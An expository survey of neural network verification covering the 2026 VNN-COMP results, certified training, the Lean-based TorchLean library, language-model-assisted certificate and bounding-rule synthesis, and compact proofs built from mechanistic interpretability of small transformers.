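*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, describes a general theorem that, for a given network, there is another that behaves almost identically and on which interval bounds work well. The textbook notes that constructing this second network probably takes exponential work. It is easy to construct an equivalent network that is harder to verify. A program called Relusplitter does this by rewriting a trained network so that it is harder to determine whether each ReLU is active or inactive. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 of the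 competition's claims about original and rewritten networks, while SuperSimple, a baseline tool that never splits cases, settled 52.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the field's annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 test sets, and the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 test sets. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and most entrants chose one with a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Each claim has a time limit, and the limits for a test set normally add up to at most six hours.

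The main track contained 3,373 claims about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. Its results on some of the test sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per claim | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
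| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Entrants vote on which test sets go into the main track, and some proposers remove claims that are too easy, so the 94 percent is not an estimate of how many claims about ordinary networks a verifier can settle. SuperSimple still settled 46 percent of the track.

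Progress is easier to measure on a fixed set of problems. When Katz and colleagues first tried to verify the collision-avoidance claims in 2017, their runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. Three tools have now settled all 186 within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. People achieved this with better bounds and faster hardware, before AI provers could have contributed much.

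The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Some of those claims let only one pixel change, though others let all 150,528 input values change. Few ReLUs can switch if the perturbation is small enough, however many weights the network has. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of the 200 claims about them. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines enclose a product less tightly than a ReLU. The traffic sign networks reduce most of their weights and signals to −1 or 1, so a tiny change in the input can make a signal jump. No tool proved any of the claims about them, most of which were false.

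None of these networks is a language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, because a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Verification covers only the two-layer network that then sorts these lists into two classes. One such network detects people asking a chatbot whether it is human. The proposers collected rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the same label. A proof shows that it does, but a new rewording may fall outside the box.

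The vision transformers have the same basic design as language models but only two or three layers, and their creators replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Dolcetti and colleagues note that typical verified networks have a few million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. They add that it is harder to specify which property generated text should have than which label an image should keep. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on *ZonoGPT*, a step towards verifying large GPT models.

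### Wrong answers

A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected. Agate had 955 rejected answers, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't measure how often the tools gave false proofs.

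False proofs are harder to detect. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the claims in advance, and the organisers reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the proposers had filtered out images on which they could find an attack, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other test sets, so it would be unwise to rely on its perfect score without further checks.

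Some test sets address this weakness. The 3-SAT networks have known answers, which exposed 14 errors by SuperSimple. SoundnessBench is built with counterexamples that the usual attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's one rejected answer and eight of NeuralSAT's came from this set.

Rounding also causes problems. In earlier years the organisers allowed for it by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the conditions, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026 a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

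Most verifiers have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so a user has to trust thousands of lines of numerical code. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want every tool that claims a property holds to output a proof that a proof assistant such as Lean could check. Such proofs would matter more as verifier code becomes easier to produce. A Stony Brook University team had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second with 3,108 settled claims and no rejected answers.

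### Training networks to be easier to verify

Unlike ordinary training, certified training optimises a network for tight bounds as well as correct answers on the training examples. The training program propagates a range around each example through the network and adds a penalty if the resulting bounds would allow a wrong label. The weights then tend towards forms that simple bounds handle well, such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) in the small example.

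Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method that mixes this penalty with training against simulated attacks. He then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes:

| Radius | Network | Correct label | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
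|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

A better prover could raise the certified share only by settling the images on which the verifier timed out. For the standard network at the larger radius, proving robustness on all of them would raise the share from 35.5 to 36.8 percent. On nearly all the uncertified images, the network is wrong or changes its answer within that radius, so there is no robustness to prove. For the wide network at the smaller radius, the share could rise by more, from 60.3 to at most 74.6 percent. The wide network is the more accurate of the two at that radius and may also be the more robust, but the verifier times out too often to tell.

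Certified training can thus produce networks with short proofs where ordinary training might not have, whereas a better prover cannot create short proofs once the weights are fixed. Dolcetti and colleagues cite findings that certified training greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, which they see as a limit on its practical use. A guarantee for two thirds of the images at a radius of two colour levels is real progress, but a company that wanted the most accurate classifier would not choose this network.

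### Where a prover with ideas could help

These proofs are long case analyses that specialised programs find by numerical search. No person writes any part of them, so a prover that saved human labour would change little. A language model that chose each case one at a time would also be far slower than a graphics processor that bounds many cases at once. People contribute ideas earlier, when they design the search. For example, the straight lines around a ReLU rest on a small theorem that holds for any weights. So do the cutting planes that α,β-CROWN uses, which are extra inequalities that tighten its bounds. Finding more theorems like these is ordinary mathematics, and AI provers should be good at it. One better bound improves every case in every proof, though the complexity results mean that some networks will remain too hard to verify.

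Insight into a particular network could shorten its proof much more. Someone who noticed that f equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x) on [0, 2] would need no case analysis. It is unclear how often an ordinarily trained network has such a simpler form, and a verifier's timeout does not show whether a given network has one. A later section describes compact proofs about a small transformer, an attempt to shorten proofs by understanding how the network works.

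Training can also supply an intermediate idea. One test set concerns a network that controls a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. To show that the drone stabilizes, its designers trained a second function that gives every state a number, which must keep falling over time. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 claims about this pair and proved 68 of them, while no other tool proved any. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest using this division of work more widely, with machine learning proposing candidate invariants (properties that stay true as a system runs) and formal tools checking them.

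Mathematical provers are more clearly useful for reasoning about the system around a network. Daggitt and colleagues proved that a small network keeps a simulated car on a straight road despite a shifting crosswind and a sensor that can be off by 0.25 metres. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre. They required that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, lie between −1.25 and 1.25. In the proof assistant Agda, they proved by induction over time that any controller that meets this condition keeps the car on the road forever. Marabou then only had to check that the trained network meets it. Choosing such a condition usually takes deep expertise in the problem, but the induction is the kind of proof that AI systems now write well.

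## TorchLean and verification code written by language models

Most neural network verifiers have no trusted checker like Lean's kernel. To address this, *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network library built inside Lean. TorchLean resembles PyTorch, a popular library for training networks. Users can define, train and run a network in it and prove theorems about that network in the same language.

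### The running network and its verified copy

A verifier usually works on a copy of the network. An engineer trains the network in PyTorch, exports it to a file in the ONNX format, and gives the file to the verifier. A proof about the file applies to the running network only if both compute the same function, and George and colleagues describe several ways they can differ.

Some exporters run the network once and record the operations it performs. If another input would take a different path through the network, the exported file omits that path. Numbers can also end up in the wrong order. An 8-by-8-pixel image is a list of 64 numbers, and if one program writes the list row by row while another reads it column by column, every picture is flipped across its diagonal. The verifier may then produce a valid proof that the network is robust on the flipped pictures.

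Rounding is harder to avoid. In the common 32-bit number format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so even the running network may not always give exactly the same output for the same input. The differences are normally tiny, but they can matter when a robustness proof has a small margin. George and colleagues cite a demonstration by Jia and Rinard that an attacker can use numerical error to refute a robustness claim.

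### One graph for running and proving

TorchLean represents a network as a computation graph, a list of operations that each take their inputs from earlier ones. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from the previous section, the list is x, ReLU(x), x − 1, ReLU(x − 1) and the final difference. TorchLean gives each operation a mathematical definition, so the whole graph defines a function that theorems can refer to.

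The same graph works with several kinds of numbers. It gives the exact value of f with real numbers and the rounded value with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, which George and colleagues wrote in Lean. With intervals, it gives bounds, such as [−1, 2] when x lies between 0 and 2. TorchLean also treats an array as a function from positions to numbers, so the order in which a computer stores the numbers can't change the array's meaning.

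The main theorem about these graphs concerns reverse-mode differentiation, or backpropagation, the method that training programs use to compute gradients. For a graph G, an input x and a list v that gives a weight to each output, the theorem states that

backprop(G, x, v) = (DG(x))ᵀ v,

where DG(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. The algorithm works backwards from the output, multiplying by the derivative of each operation. When several operations use the same value, it adds up their contributions. In the small network, x reaches the output by two routes. At x = 1.5 both ReLUs are on, so the routes contribute 1 and −1 and the derivative is 0. At x = 0.5 only the first ReLU is on, so the derivative is 1. At x = 1 the second ReLU has a corner, where the ordinary derivative does not exist, and the theorem excludes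 such points.

The theorem assumes that the derivative rule for each operation is correct. George and colleagues proved this separately for many operations, including matrix multiplication and a basic form of attention, but not for pooling or for complete GPT-style networks.

Verification needs correct derivatives because some safety claims contain them. For example, the proofs about the drone in the previous section require the output of a second network to keep falling. If time is continuous, that is a claim about the second network's derivative. The theorem guarantees that backpropagation computes the derivative correctly for any weights. But whether the output keeps falling depends on the weights, so someone still has to check each trained network.

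### How Lean checks bounds from other tools

TorchLean can compute interval and CROWN bounds itself, but specialised verifiers find tighter ones. So TorchLean lets an outside program search for bounds and save them in a file, which a checker written in Lean tests. The file contains bounds for every step in the graph and can include the slopes the outside program chose for the lines that bound each ReLU.

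The checker goes through the graph from input to output, recomputing the bounds at each step from the bounds at earlier steps. It rejects the file if the file's bounds are tighter than its own. Finally, it checks that the output bounds imply the desired property. Suppose a file for the small network on [0, 2] gives an upper bound of 0.5 for ReLU(x − 1). Since x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, the checker computes an upper bound of 1 and rejects the file.

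George and colleagues proved in Lean that this procedure is sound for interval bounds. If the bounds at every step follow from the earlier bounds by one of the supported rules, the true values lie within them. The proof is by induction over the graph and applies to any weights.

Checking takes less work than searching, because the outside program may try many slopes while the checker uses only the final ones. If the proof splits the inputs into cases, the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input set. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of cases, so checking a proof with a million cases is still a large computation.

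### What TorchLean has checked so far

George and colleagues tested 30 claims about networks that recognise handwritten digits, in the format of the verification competition:

| Program | Method | Claims established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Interval bounds | 0 | 6.05 seconds |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 seconds |
| Lean | CROWN with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 seconds |
| Outside tool on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 seconds |
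| Outside tool on an A100 graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 seconds |

Lean confirmed fewer than half of the claims that the outside tool could establish. The imported slopes made Lean faster but did not let it establish more claims. George and colleagues think that establishing more would require better bounds on the intermediate steps, or splitting into cases.

Even the six confirmed claims have a weaker guarantee than Lean proofs of mathematical theorems. A program written in Lean confirmed them, but Lean's kernel did not check a proof of each claim. For this test, the program used ordinary floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about.

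Another experiment used a much smaller model, a linear classifier with 64 inputs and 10 outputs. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each input value. Each check took only 0.032 milliseconds on average because bounding a linear formula takes one pass of arithmetic, so the result doesn't show how long checking a deep network would take.

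TorchLean's exact, bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic is much slower than PyTorch. In one step of a controller experiment, a program looks for states in which the controller breaks its safety condition. With networks of width 100 and ten candidate states, this step took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

A user of TorchLean still has to trust several things that Lean has not verified:

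- **GPU kernels**, the programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. TorchLean has a mathematical definition of each operation, but no proof that the GPU code follows it.
- **The processor's arithmetic.** No proof connects a particular chip and its settings to the 32-bit model in Lean.
- **The import program.** A Python script converts ONNX files and their specifications for Lean, so networks from outside still go through a conversion that could change them.
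- **Arb and FLINT**, outside libraries that can supply bounds for functions such as exp and tanh.
- **Part of TorchLean's own compiler.** The proof that it produces the right graph covers only a restricted class of programs.

George and colleagues write that one purpose of the library is to state such assumptions openly. This lets an engineer see which assumption to test, but a proof about the graph does not guarantee what the physical machine will do.

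### Theorems for all networks and calculations for one

The theorems about derivatives and interval bounds hold for every network built from the supported operations, so they are the kind of general mathematics AI provers can help with. Deciding whether one trained network is robust around one image is a calculation with that network's weights, and it has to be repeated if the weights change.

AI provers could speed up the general part considerably. According to George and colleagues, each new operation needs a definition, a derivative rule, bounding rules, a treatment of rounding and a certificate checker. Most of this seems to require more labour rather than new ideas. Adding these would let Lean handle more kinds of networks, but would not by itself make the bounds on any of them tight enough to be useful. A new general theorem can also shorten the calculation, most directly by providing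 a better bounding rule.

### Bounding rules proposed by a language model

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write bounding rules, which take the range of an operation's input and return bounds on its output. Verifiers already have good rules for ReLU, but researchers keep inventing other operations, and each one needs a rule that is sound for every input range.

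One of their examples is HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. A natural but unsound rule for its upper bound is to use the line that joins the function's values at the two ends of the input range. On the range from −6 to 6 this line is (x + 6)/12, which is only 0.75 at x = 3, where the function has already reached 1. The steeper line (x + 6)/9 works on this range because it reaches 1 at x = 3 and is never below the function. A general rule needs a formula for this steeper line in terms of the ends of the range, and other formulas for ranges that include only one corner of the function or none.

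In Gu and colleagues' system, a language model writes candidate rules in a small specialised programming language. A program first checks them for errors such as missing brackets or undefined names, and a second model tries to repair any errors. A tool called ProveSound then uses the logic solver Z3 to look for an input range and a value on which the rule fails. If there are none, the rule is sound for all ranges. Otherwise, the first model tries again, using the counterexample and a score that measures how far the rule is from being sound. The score lets the system build on a rule that is nearly right instead of starting over.

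Gu and colleagues report that the machine-written rules performed about as well as handwritten ones for common operations. They also obtained precise rules for more complicated operations that had none in the literature. For example, DeepPoly, the widely used bounding method they worked with, had no rule for HardSigmoid that was sound for all ranges. They found a HardSigmoid rule with Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model that is now far behind the best, so current models could probably do more.

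The cost function is zero for every sound rule, however loose. For example, the rule that HardSigmoid always lies between 0 and 1 is sound but ignores the input range. A system meant to improve verifiers would also have to reward tightness, which it could measure by running each rule on sample networks.

This is a limited form of transfer. Once Z3 has confirmed a rule, a verifier can use it on any network that contains the operation, and the rule may make some properties provable for the first time. But the language model never processes a trained network's weights, and the verifier still has to apply the rule throughout each network.

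### Certificates for systems described by equations

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses language models and Lean to prove properties of individual dynamical systems rather than trained networks. These systems, such as a model of a vehicle or a robot, change over time according to explicit equations.

LLM2Cert looks for two kinds of certificate. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that never rises as the system moves, which shows that the system is stable around a resting point. A barrier certificate defines a boundary that separates the starting states from the unsafe states and that the system can never cross. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that, for any system, a function satisfying certain conditions guarantees stability or safety. For each new system, a language model proposes a formula for the function, which must then be proved to satisfy those conditions.

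In one of their examples, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The language model proposed the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a formula for the controls. W is positive inside the unit circle around the origin and negative outside it. The system starts inside the circle, and the forbidden disc lies entirely outside. To prove that the system avoids the disc, it is enough to show that W increases whenever the system is on the circle, because the system then moves back inside.

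Logic solvers quickly confirmed that the controls stay within their limits and that the circle separates the starting states from the forbidden ones. The last condition includes a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The language model then wrote a Lean proof, which succeeded on the third attempt. The proof splits the rate at which W increases into a part that is at least 1 on the circle, a part that is at least −0.7 and a part that is never negative, so the rate on the circle is at least 0.3.

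Cao and colleagues compared LLM2Cert with five earlier methods on the 51 systems that at least one of those methods could handle. LLM2Cert verified 40. The earlier methods together verified 19 under their own conditions, which may allow small numerical errors or ignore states close to the resting point. Only 11 of those 19 certificates passed a recheck under the strict conditions. LLM2Cert failed to verify two systems that an earlier method had verified under its own conditions. The benchmark deliberately includes systems that solvers handle badly, which may explain part of the gap.

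LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems in the full benchmark, compared with 57 using solvers alone and 60 using Lean alone. Solvers were much faster when they worked, and Lean mainly helped with functions such as sines and cosines. Of 26 first Lean proofs that failed, the model repaired 21 when it received detailed, organised error messages, but only one when it was told just that the proof had failed.

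Here a better prover does help with individual systems, because each one takes up only a few lines, so a short argument about it can exist. If a trained network replaced the control formula, the last condition in the example would contain all of the network's weights, and there might be no short argument. Three of the earlier methods had part of this problem because they trained neural networks as certificates. LLM2Cert avoids it by having the language model write a formula instead. For systems with a trained controller, one could still divide the work and let a specialised verifier handle the network, as Daggitt and colleagues did for their simulated car.

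### Networks that a language model wrote

A limited search of preprints up to late November 2026 found no case of an AI prover proving a property of a specific trained network. Such results may exist, but they are not common. Vibecheck, the verifier that Claude Code wrote, does prove properties of trained networks, but like other verifiers it does so by numerical calculation.

The closest work concerns networks whose weights a language model wrote directly, without training. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes and repairs the weights of a network that chooses actions. The language model gets feedback from a program that calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 networks that a language model had written from plain-language descriptions.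 It proved 12 of them exactly correct in 32-bit arithmetic on every input in a stated domain, one after correcting a single constant. The proofs used solvers, induction and exhaustive checks rather than a Lean prover, and each took about a minute of computing or less.

One of these networks has 31,298 weights and checks the Luhn checksum, a rule that catches mistyped card numbers. There are 10¹⁶ possible strings of 16 digits, far too many to test one by one. But the network's hidden units depend only on a total computed from the digits, and that total has 145 possible values. The proof therefore needs 145 cases and takes 0.1 seconds.

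Bhattacharjee and colleagues also avoid the rounding problem for most of their networks. The 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to no more than this, no rounding occurs in any order of addition. The same argument works for short binary fractions. It fails if the hardware uses lower precision, which some common settings allow. In 16-bit arithmetic, a network that measures distances in mazes starts to give wrong answers at 684 steps. Trained weights are rarely whole numbers or short binary fractions, so a proof about a trained network usually has to bound the rounding errors.

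The Luhn proof is short because the language model built the total into the network. Training would be unlikely to produce the same design. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for checksums of this type, the gradients used in training carry almost no information about which checksum the network should learn. When training does succeed, the network may contain a quantity that would shorten a proof in the same way, but someone has to find it in the weights because nobody put it there deliberately.

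## Compact proofs about a transformer that finds the largest number

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights to try to work out what procedure the network carries out. Knowing this procedure might shorten a proof about the network, much as using the total of the digits shortened the Luhn proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a very small transformer.

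### The network and the claim

The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, and none of the ReLU-style layers that language models have between their attention layers. The attention head gives each number a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses these weights to average information about the numbers. The network then scores each of the 64 possible answers and returns the one with the highest score.

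Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on this task, each from a different random seed, which sets the starting weights. On average, the networks answered correctly for 99.92 percent of all possible inputs. They also trained 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

The researchers wanted to prove, for each network, that it is right on at least a share b of all possible inputs. Random sampling could estimate this share, but they wanted to find out whether formal reasoning about a trained network can ever take less computation than running it on every input.

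Each proof by Gross and colleagues consists of a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a lower bound b on its accuracy, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The bound is tight if b is close to the true accuracy. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because anyone who checks the proof has to repeat them. A compact proof is therefore quick to check, but it may be very hard to find, since its length doesn't include the time people spend studying the network to design the program.

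Some bounds require no understanding of the network. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid lower bound on accuracy and takes almost no compute. A program that runs the network on half the inputs and counts the rest as wrong can prove an accuracy of about 50 percent with half the compute needed to check every input. Understanding the network is useful only if it leads to a better bound than this for the same compute.

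### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and the proof takes roughly 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. That takes about a minute to compute, but each additional number in the input multiplies the cases by 64. With 20 numbers, the proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

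To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues studied the parameters of one network and then confirmed that the other 150 work the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4 on average, and the order of the numbers hardly affects it. For the input (10, 49, 50, 3), the number 50 gets about 77 percent of the weight and 49 gets nearly all the rest. For (49, 49, 50, 49), the three 49s together get about 47 percent, so the network scores 50 above 49 by a much smaller margin.

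The cubic proof uses only part of this explanation. Because attention takes an average, the comparison between the right answer and any wrong answer depends on a sum with one term for each number in the input. For example, ignoring the effect of order, if the network is right on (5, 50, 5, 9) and (20, 50, 20, 9), it must also be right on (5, 50, 20, 9), because the sum for that input lies exactly halfway between the sums for the other two.

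The proof therefore only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. (The last number needs separate treatment because the network calculates the attention weights from it.) There are 87,360 ways to choose these numbers, and each choice gives a few cases, depending on how many copies there are. Order has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order in each case. It establishes an accuracy of 95.3 percent, on average across the 151 networks, with about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force.

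The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The vocabulary here has 64 tokens, but a language model might have 50,000, whose cube is 125 trillion. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that consider only pairs of numbers. These sub-cubic proofs use the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number. They group together all the numbers well below the largest one and assume that the head copies whichever of them would do the most harm. If the network would still be right, the proof covers the whole group. Otherwise, the whole group is counted as wrong.

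Like interval bounds, these proofs lose accuracy by taking the worst case of each part separately. For example, suppose two parts contribute −y and y + z to a score, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −1 or 1. Their sum is z, which is never below −1. But the separate minimums are −10 and −1, which add to −11, because the first uses y = 10 and the second uses y = 0. The solution is to move y, the average of the second part over z, into the first part before taking minimums. The parts are then 0 and z, and the bound is −1. This rearrangement raised the average bound in the sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

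The attention scores allow a further saving. They form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so the table is approximately rank one, meaning that 64 scores describe it almost completely. The low-rank proof works with this main pattern and bounds the remainder. The quadratic proof also avoids multiplying the matrices that make up the remainder.

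| Proof | Fact about the network | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | It averages over the numbers, and their order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention rises with size and hardly depends on the last number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | One row describes most of the attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | The same, without multiplying out the remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

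Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants that use different tricks in different parts of the calculation. In a network of this size, the sub-cubic proofs all take a similar number of operations, so the quadratic one loses more than half of the bound while saving almost no computation. It would have an advantage only in networks with larger vocabularies and longer internal vectors.

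The cubic proof also works for longer inputs. It established average accuracies of 94.1 percent for 5 numbers, 91.4 percent for 10 and 88.4 percent for 20, in under two minutes. For 20 numbers it takes about 2²⁹ operations instead of 2¹⁴⁸.

The compact proofs are evidence against two of the sceptics' hypotheses, at least in their strongest form. Although the network learned its weights in training, simple facts about its parts serve as lemmas that make the proof far shorter. The proof's length also doesn't have to grow exponentially with the input's. But the task can be described in one line, and the researchers knew in advance what a correct network should compute.

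### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks, but proofs were so hard to get that he came to value them more as a way to grade explanations. A common way to test an explanation is to disable or randomise the parts of the network that it leaves out and see whether the network still behaves as expected. The explanation "the whole network does it" passes this test perfectly because it leaves nothing out. It would fail a test based on proof length, because it doesn't shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

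Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about a billion, because it treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the low-rank proof about 4,000. The quality of the explanation also affects the bound. When they ran the same proof on different networks, the bound tended to be tighter for those whose attention tables were closer to rank one.

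Where the researchers could not shorten the proof, they generally lacked an explanation. For example, they knew that the head copies numbers, but they had no compact explanation of how its weights do this, so every proof had to multiply out the copying matrices. However, the proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insight about the network. The results so far are therefore stronger evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it than that searching for short proofs produces understanding.

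### Structureless noise

The quadratic proof is weak because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and the entries left in each after removing its main pattern look random. They have little effect when the network runs, but a proof has to show that their effect is small.

A simplified calculation shows why this is difficult. Suppose that every remaining entry is 1 or −1. The vectors inside this network have 32 entries, so each entry in the product of the four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each 1 or −1. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically around 181 in magnitude. A proof that uses only the size of the entries has to allow for every term having the same sign, so its bound is 32,768. In the actual network, Gross and colleagues treated the matrices separately and obtained an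 error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the resulting accuracy bound trivial.

The nearly perpendicular random vectors from the first section cause the same problem. Suppose a network represents each of a million concepts by a random vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The overlap between two of these vectors is typically about 0.01. If 100 other concepts are active at once, their overlaps with a given concept partly cancel, and the total interference is usually about 0.1. But if all 100 overlaps had the same sign, the interference would be about 1, as strong as the concept's own signal.

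If the vectors are random, a short formula predicts the typical interference, but a proof about these particular vectors can't rely on them being typical. Comparing every pair would require about 500 billion comparisons of 10,000 entries each, while reading all the vectors once takes only 10 billion steps. Even after comparing every pair, the proof would have to account for which 100 concepts can be active together.

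Multiplying the matrices out removes the problem in this small network. Gross agreed with Filan that this would not take much computation even in a large model, if the model contained only matrix multiplications. Real models have nonlinear operations such as ReLU between the matrices, so one would have to consider the different ways the noise could affect those operations. That can take as much computation as running the model on every input.

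Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of the proof work goes into error terms, which means bounding how far the trained network departs from an idealised version of it. Checking that the idealised version solves the task takes very little computation. Gross compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts as a poison.

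Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise stays small. If they are right, more labour or new ideas won't produce a short proof in those cases, because none exists. They suggest settling for well-founded estimates instead. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has pursued this approach because it considers proof too strict a standard, as the next section describes.

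### Networks that combine permutations or add numbers

Later projects applied the method to harder tasks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine permutations of five objects. The network receives two of the 120 possible permutations and has to identify the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out both.

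Two earlier papers had proposed different explanations of how these networks work. Wu and colleagues turned one explanation into a proof, but it gave no useful bound for any network. The explanation was correct about individual neurons but did not specify enough about how they combine.

Their own explanation describes an idealised network with a symmetry. The gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong answer is the same for every input, so running it once checks all 14,400 inputs. The proof bounds the difference between the scores of the idealised and trained networks. For any input where this difference is smaller than the gap, the trained network must be right.

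Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them. Each proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was 0 for about half of the networks. Many of these did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons that the symmetry requires. The researchers discovered this gap in their understanding through the failed proofs. But they warn that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because an unnecessarily pessimistic step in the proof can also cause it.

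Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers with a ReLU layer. The transformers add two numbers modulo 59, like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Earlier researchers knew what information entered and left the ReLU layer but could confirm what the layer did only by trying every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the exact area is

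∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few multiples of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The formula holds because shifting φ by k(a + b)/2 removes a and b from inside the ReLU. What remains there is the same for every input, so one calculation covers them all.

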